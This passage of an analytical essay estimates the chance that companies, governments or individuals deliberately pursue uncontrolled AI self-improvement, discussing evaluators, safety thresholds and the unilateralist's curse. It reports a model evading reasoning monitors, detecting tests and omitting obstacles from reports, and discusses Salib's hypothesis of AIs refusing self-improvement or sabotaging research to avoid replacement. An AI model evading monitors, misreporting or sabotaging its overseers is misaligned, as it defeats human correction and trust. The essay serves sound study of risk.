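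The small number of evaluators is also a problem. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's main platform at a time, so each of the six METR evaluators would have about 5,000 to watch.

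Still, Anthropic made a real concession by accepting findings that it cannot veto. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so pressure may partly explain the concession. The evaluators can see whether people still make the decisions, but they cannot stop a run. In 2026 METR and other outside reviewers found gaps in the systems that leading labs use to monitor their own AI agents.

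OpenAI promised similar access in September and said in October that it was still finalising contracts. That month it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Even if the company was right that the employees broke its rules, staff who are afraid to speak would tell evaluators less.

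### When models reached the thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three dangers that the company formally tracks. A model rated "High" in any of them could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one rated "Critical" could open new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with either rating, and also during development if the model is rated Critical.

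OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement. The next month, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety framework. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

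GPT-6.2 Astra received a High rating in November. The tests behind the rating included finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, writing faster code for one of its chips, and improving a trained model on a fixed budget. OpenAI disclosed the rating and strengthened its safeguards before release, as its rules required.

The safeguards, however, depend partly on monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests. Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and more often left known obstacles out of its reports. The dangers OpenAI analyses include a model altering test results or misleading researchers about experiments in ways that look like ordinary work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting the High rating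 but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

Anthropic also said in its stock-market filing that it has crossed its own threshold, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. Investors may welcome faster research, so the admission may have helped the company as well as embarrassed it.

Neither company's threshold is known to require a halt to automated research. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral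 failed.

The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. The grades also rest mainly on public documents, which favours companies that publish a lot. But it is easier to check whether a company has dropped a written pledge than to judge what grade it deserves.

Axios printed no reply from the four companies about their pledges. Mistral, which had not been accused of dropping a pledge, objected that the method penalised open models, and argued that a few companies deciding in secret what is safe for everyone is also a danger. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic has separately said it would slow or pause if its global competitors did the same in a "verifiable manner". This is a reasonable position for a company in a race, but it commits Anthropic to far less than a promise to stop at a fixed danger level would.

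An organisation can also behave better than its written pledge. Two months after the institute's finding, OpenAI paused its most advanced training without waiting for anyone else.

### One lab, one startup and one open-source project

The table applies the seven indicators to OpenAI, to the startup Recursive and to autoresearch, the program Andrej Karpathy published for running experiments overnight.

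| Indicator | OpenAI | Recursive | autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published aims | A supervised automated researcher by March 2028 | Full automation of the scientific method | Progress without the user's involvement |
| Spending on oversight | Stricter containment and monitoring since July | Not public | None needed for a small model |
| Human approval | People set priorities and decide on releases | Automated checks for cheating; human role not public | No approval of individual changes |
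| Past promises | Weakened its pledge to pause, then paused anyway | Too new to have much of a record | None made |
| Staff understanding | Some researchers say they hardly read code | Not public | The owner can read one short file |
| Dissenters | Disputed dismissals in October | Nothing known | Does not apply |
| Power to stop | Management has used it; the board's role is unclear | Not public, though Amazon could cut off its chips | The owner can turn it off |

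The evidence suggests that OpenAI wants control and has made sacrifices to keep some of it, while its staff understand less of the work than before. Its pauses have lasted only weeks, and its managers may not know what they would do if a longer one meant losing to Anthropic or Google. Outsiders also cannot establish why OpenAI fired the three employees, and the reason would be some of the best evidence available.

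Recursive is harder to judge. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it uses automated review to catch systems gaming their scores, and acknowledges that safety remains an open research problem. Its leaders therefore know about the danger and are continuing. But almost nothing public shows whether people there still approve, understand and can stop the work. The company's silence is weak evidence of its intentions, because a careful startup with no legal duty to report might publish just as little. A few comprehension audits would be more informative than mission statements.

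Karpathy's project has the most reckless-sounding aim of the three but the least power to do harm. Bodkin and colleagues leave such projects out of their proposal, arguing that consequential RSI needs frontier models, large datasets and a great deal of compute. The indicators also fail here because they are meant for organisations, whereas anyone can download this program and decide what to use it for. The best evidence of a user's intention is the page of instructions they write for the agent, which is usually on a private computer.

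## Estimating the probability that someone tries

Outsiders can't see every instruction given to an AI agent left running overnight or attend every board meeting, so any estimate of whether somebody will deliberately pursue uncontrolled self-improvement has to add up many small, uncertain chances. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate. The forecasts people quote are mostly about when AI will be able to improve itself without help, rather than whether anyone will let it.

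### What the forecasts are about

The best-known forecast comes from Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), published in May, he put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He meant a system powerful enough to plausibly build its own successor. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he imagined telling a system to make a better version of itself, after which it "just goes off and does that completely autonomously". Someone would still have to give that instruction, and a company with such a system could choose not to, or could check every result.

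When Clark moved his forecast from 2028 to 2027 in October, he was again forecasting ability, specifically when full RSI would "become possible". NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he did so partly because of new mathematical results that looked creative, since he had considered creativity the main thing AI had yet to show.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also moved its forecast earlier after METR reported on the pace of work at Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Until then, the most bullish of them had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. They define the milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI systems that do research than only the best human researchers in the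 world, though it could still keep both. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and whether to slow down is the choice that matters most here.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is slightly too fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Such a takeover could happen without anybody choosing to give up control.

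The interviews that Severin Field described in his newsletter are more direct evidence of how companies might behave. The full study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), reports that 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the strongest research systems for their own use. In twelve interviews, researchers mentioned the advantage of keeping such systems from competitors, and in ten they mentioned the shortage of chips, since a chip that serves a customer can't run an experiment. In ten, they mentioned the need for revenue, which is a reason to release models. The expectation of internal use was weaker when researchers gave a clear answer about whether labs would release models able to do AI research. In half of those 20 answers they expected the models to stay internal, and in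 a fifth they expected release.

These figures describe a small group, not the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts or recommendations. Since the interviews in August and September 2025, OpenAI has released a model that it rates "High" for self-improvement, so the prediction has held only in part. It is still relevant because a project that runs entirely inside a company is harder for outsiders to stop.

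### Many actors, and the most optimistic one

Even if each actor is unlikely to try, at least one may well do so. Suppose that 20 companies could each start an uncontrolled project, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. For N such actors who each have a probability p of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 50 actors at 5% each, it is about 92%.

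The company that went ahead would probably not be typical. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses cases in which any one of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects everybody. Each actor estimates whether the act would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some random error. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the highest one determines whether the act happens, because only one actor needs to go ahead. This is the unilateralist's curse, and the Center for AI Safety has given ChaosGPT as an example of it.

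In their model, the act has a true value, and each actor sees that value plus an error drawn from a bell curve. The table uses their formula to show the chance that at least one actor wrongly concludes that a harmful act is worth doing. Harm is measured in units of the typical error (one standard deviation).

| Actors | Harm of 1 | Harm of 2 | Harm of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
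| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 13% |

The unilateralist's curse is stronger when people's errors are larger compared with the harm, so it is weak when the harm is obvious. Informed people's estimates of the danger from recursive self-improvement (RSI) vary enormously, so the errors must be large, but the harm could be large too.

Bostrom and colleagues give real examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, saying that a few "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but had not. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the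 German threat. Rotblat's case is closer to the companies' position because fear of a rival led him to tell others.

An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, four actors who all reason this way should act only if the benefit looks larger than one standard deviation, rather than larger than zero. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse doesn't affect every group of agents, because rational agents allow for their own fallibility. Companies in a race are badly placed to make this correction, because each expects the others to go ahead and so doesn't see itself as the only one in favour.

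Another objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the past doesn't clearly support them. Much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval, and the paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting. In their model, the problem is also worse when nobody can undo the act, as might be true of an AI that no one can stop.

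The same arithmetic makes a pause less likely. If a pause needs every company to join, any one of them can prevent it, so the outcome depends on the company most doubtful about pausing.

### Borrowing a method from biosecurity

The curse treats all actors as equally able to act, which is plainly wrong for RSI. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) accounts for unequal actors when estimating the risk from biological weapons. It compares the danger from many people with few resources to the danger from a few powerful actors, and models an attack as a chain of steps that the attacker must complete. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them.

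*Who Should We Fear More* concludes that if an attack takes many steps, the likely culprit is a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that one strong actor has a 90% chance of success at each step and 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance. If they all attempt an attack with five steps, the strong actor has a 59% chance of succeeding, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one weak actor succeeds. With two steps, the strong actor's chance rises to 81%, but about 100 weak actors would be expected to succeed.

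| Steps | Expected successes, one strong actor | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 10 |

Removing two steps makes the weak actors a hundred times more dangerous but hardly helps the strong one. A free tool that handled one difficult step could therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of people who want to try.

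If the steps are unequal, the hardest one determines who can succeed. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that the hardest step in making a new disease is testing how it would spread in the real world, which is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. He concludes that only well-funded groups who intend harm could do it, so governments should look for large programmes instead of restricting tools that thousands of scientists use. For RSI, the hardest step is probably getting enough chips to train a successor, so those able to succeed would also be large organisations, namely companies and governments.

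Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on such a chain, considering only single people or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic. He multiplied the number of people with relevant training by the shares who could make a virus, would avoid being caught and would try, and then by the chance that the virus caused an epidemic. He estimated that, without further safeguards, AI able to coach amateurs through the laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range for the second figure was 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median was somewhat lower, at 0.6%.

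Righetti had case studies of past attacks and attempts, yet the top of his range is about 85 times the bottom. Nobody has a comparable record for uncontrolled RSI.

### A worked estimate

The same method can give a rough answer for RSI. For each kind of actor, multiply the number of actors by three chances:

- Motive is the chance that an actor would knowingly start or continue self-improvement that nobody could properly review or stop.
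- Means is the chance that it could run full RSI by the end of 2028.
- The last is the chance that nobody stops it before the process is under way.

Every input below is invented to show how the sum works, though some evidence bears on most of them.

| Actor | Number | Motive | Means | Not stopped | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Governments | 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
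| Individuals | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Destructive groups | 100 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The total is about 1.02 expected attempts. This is an average over possible futures, some with two or three attempts and others with none, so an attempt isn't certain. If attempts happen independently, the chance of none is e^(−1.02), or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. The earlier example of 20 actors at 5% gives the same result because it happens to imply about one expected attempt too.

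The 15 companies stand for the frontier labs, their main Chinese rivals and the best-funded startups. The 0.2 for means implies that about three of them could do it in time. Sarma and colleagues note that labs do not systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much compute it gets, so outsiders can't replace this guess with data. The 0.9 reflects how little the law now limits research inside a company. Possible government intervention came up in seven of Field's interviews, and one researcher at a frontier lab predicted that "the FBI would raid them". If that prediction is right, the figure should be much lower than 0.9.

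Governments get a low motive because rulers want AI that obeys them, and a high chance of not being stopped because only other governments could stop them. The 10,000 individuals are people willing to let agents run unsupervised. That number is plausible, since people registered more than 18,000 automatons within days, but without chips almost none of these individuals could run full RSI. Destructive groups, which represent Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, have a motive of 1 by definition, and police and intelligence agencies watch many of them.

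Companies account for 79% of the total. The other three rows together would give only a 19% chance of an attempt. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 64% |
| Company motive 0.05 | 0.35 | 29% |
| Company motive 0.6 | 1.83 | 84% |
| Company means 0.1 | 0.62 | 46% |
| Government motive 0.2 | 1.17 | 69% |
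| Individuals' means 10 times higher | 1.43 | 76% |
| Individuals' means 100 times higher | 5.48 | Over 99% |

Company motive matters most to the estimate. Halving company means would have the same effect as halving company motive, but forecasts and chip counts put some limits on means, whereas a reasonable person could put motive at 0.05 or at 0.6. Someone who favors 0.05 would point to OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delayed training run, which involved some sacrifice. Someone who favors 0.6 would point to the dropped pledges, or agree with a professor Field interviewed, who expected people to become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them "by all means".

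The individuals' row adds almost nothing to the probability now, but it could grow very quickly. Like Sandberg and Nelson's weak actors, these people are numerous and willing, and lack only one thing they need. If some new method let one in a thousand of them run full RSI on rented chips, an attempt would be nearly certain whatever the companies decided.

### When actors move together

The 64% figure assumes that 20 companies, each with a 5% chance of trying, decide independently, which is false. If they all always made the same decision, the chance of an attempt would be 5%. It could be anywhere between 5% and 64%, depending on how closely they follow one another. It could even be higher than 64% if companies tended to start only when the others held back.

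The most obvious link between actors is the technology. Suppose there is a 60% chance that full RSI becomes possible by the end of 2028, which was Clark's figure in May, and that otherwise nobody has the means. To keep each actor's overall chance the same, its chance of having the means must be higher in the futures where RSI is possible. In those futures, the expected number of attempts is then 1.7 and the chance of at least one is 82%. In the others, there are no attempts. The overall chance of at least one attempt is 60% of 82%, or 49%. The expected number of attempts hasn't changed, but they are concentrated in the futures where RSI is possible.

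Rivalry also links the companies, since each may start because it expects the others to. Companies that copy the first one add to the number of attempts but don't make the first more likely. A general belief that somebody is about to start could make a first attempt more likely, because it could lead several companies to start at once. A law, a shared limit or a serious accident could make all of them less likely to start.

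Individuals' chances of having the means are correlated because many of them use the same models. When a company publishes the weights of a stronger model, thousands of people gain the same ability on the same day. A weakness that lets users switch off a popular model's refusals would have a similar effect. The means input for individuals is therefore better treated as one uncertain number shared by all 10,000 than as 10,000 independent chances.

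When actors' decisions share causes, the probability that at least one of them tries is usually lower than the sum of their individual probabilities, but several attempts become more likely. Preparing for several attempts would mean planning to deal with multiple uncontrolled projects at once, perhaps after a period with none.

### What counts as an attempt

The estimate counts only actors who knowingly go ahead without control. Other definitions give very different answers.

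Counting only people who want to lose control excludes almost all companies and governments. If the chance of having that motive is one in a thousand for companies and governments and one in a hundred for individuals, and the figures for destructive groups stay the same, the expected number of attempts falls to 0.03 and the chance of at least one falls to 3%. Destructive groups account for most of the remaining expected attempts, and the estimate depends heavily on guesses about people who hide.

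A broader definition would count any company that approves research it no longer understands. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and point out that people can supervise and approve the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic without understanding it. If every company with the means eventually worked this way, company motive would be 1 and the chance of an attempt 95%. But this definition includes executives who think they are still in control, so it no longer measures intention.

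A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, sets a still broader line: no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Taken literally, that line was crossed in February 2026 by Automaton, whose agents could rewrite their own code with no one approving the changes. On that reading, someone has already tried, so the probability is 100%, and the attempt has so far been harmless.

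One forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. Forecasts have the same problem. It is easy to check whether "AI edits its own code without approval", but some harmless programs do that too. "Nobody can reliably stop the process" describes the real worry, but it may be impossible to confirm until somebody tries to stop it.

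### Would the AI go along with it?

These calculations all assume that an AI told to improve itself would do so. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that many would not. He starts from the standard reasons to think advanced AI could be dangerous to people, which are that giving a powerful system the right goals is hard and that systems with the wrong goals tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. He argues that an AI that can build a more capable AI faces the same problem with its successor. When he writes about AIs "fearing" things, he means only that they would act as if they did.

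Salib argues that an AI may be unable to copy its goals into a new system, because its real goals may differ from those its makers trained it to pursue. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, in places where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a place with more keys than it needed, it kept collecting the useless ones, apparently having learned to value keys for themselves. A successor trained on the same rewards might learn to value something else. The first AI could not copy its real goals directly either, because nobody, including the AI, can yet read them from billions of parameters. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each cared only about what it achieved itself.

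Salib then asks in what order three abilities would appear:

1. Recognising the danger from a more capable AI
2. Building such an AI
3. Making it share its builder's goals

He expects this order because each ability seems to require most of the one before. An AI that had the first two but not the third would decline to improve itself, and progress would level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have time to solve the third problem first. He thinks a few such AIs could also coordinate on this refusal, since they might read one another's code. He thinks they might even sabotage human research to prevent a stronger system.

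Salib admits several weaknesses in the argument. People can keep improving an AI without its cooperation. They can also use narrow systems with no model of their own goals, which would have no reason to refuse. An AI that had solved the third problem could improve itself safely by its own standards, even if the result was bad for people.

His evidence is also dated. In 2024 he pointed out that GPT-4 could explain the danger but was not very good at machine-learning research. Claude Opus 5.5 now chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving the behaviour of a stronger model. AI agents do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and the only possible public sign of the resistance he predicted is the unexplained TasteVal refusals. But people were directing all this work, so it doesn't show what an AI would do if it could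 choose for itself.

It would not be very reassuring if an AI secretly sabotaged its owners' research to avoid being replaced, because it would already be out of their control, even if it had never improved itself.

Salib's argument is also more about whether an attempt succeeds than whether anyone makes one, because someone who starts the process and finds that the AI refuses has still tried. If refusals stopped half of all attempts before they started, the 64% would fall to 40%, but a determined person could switch models.
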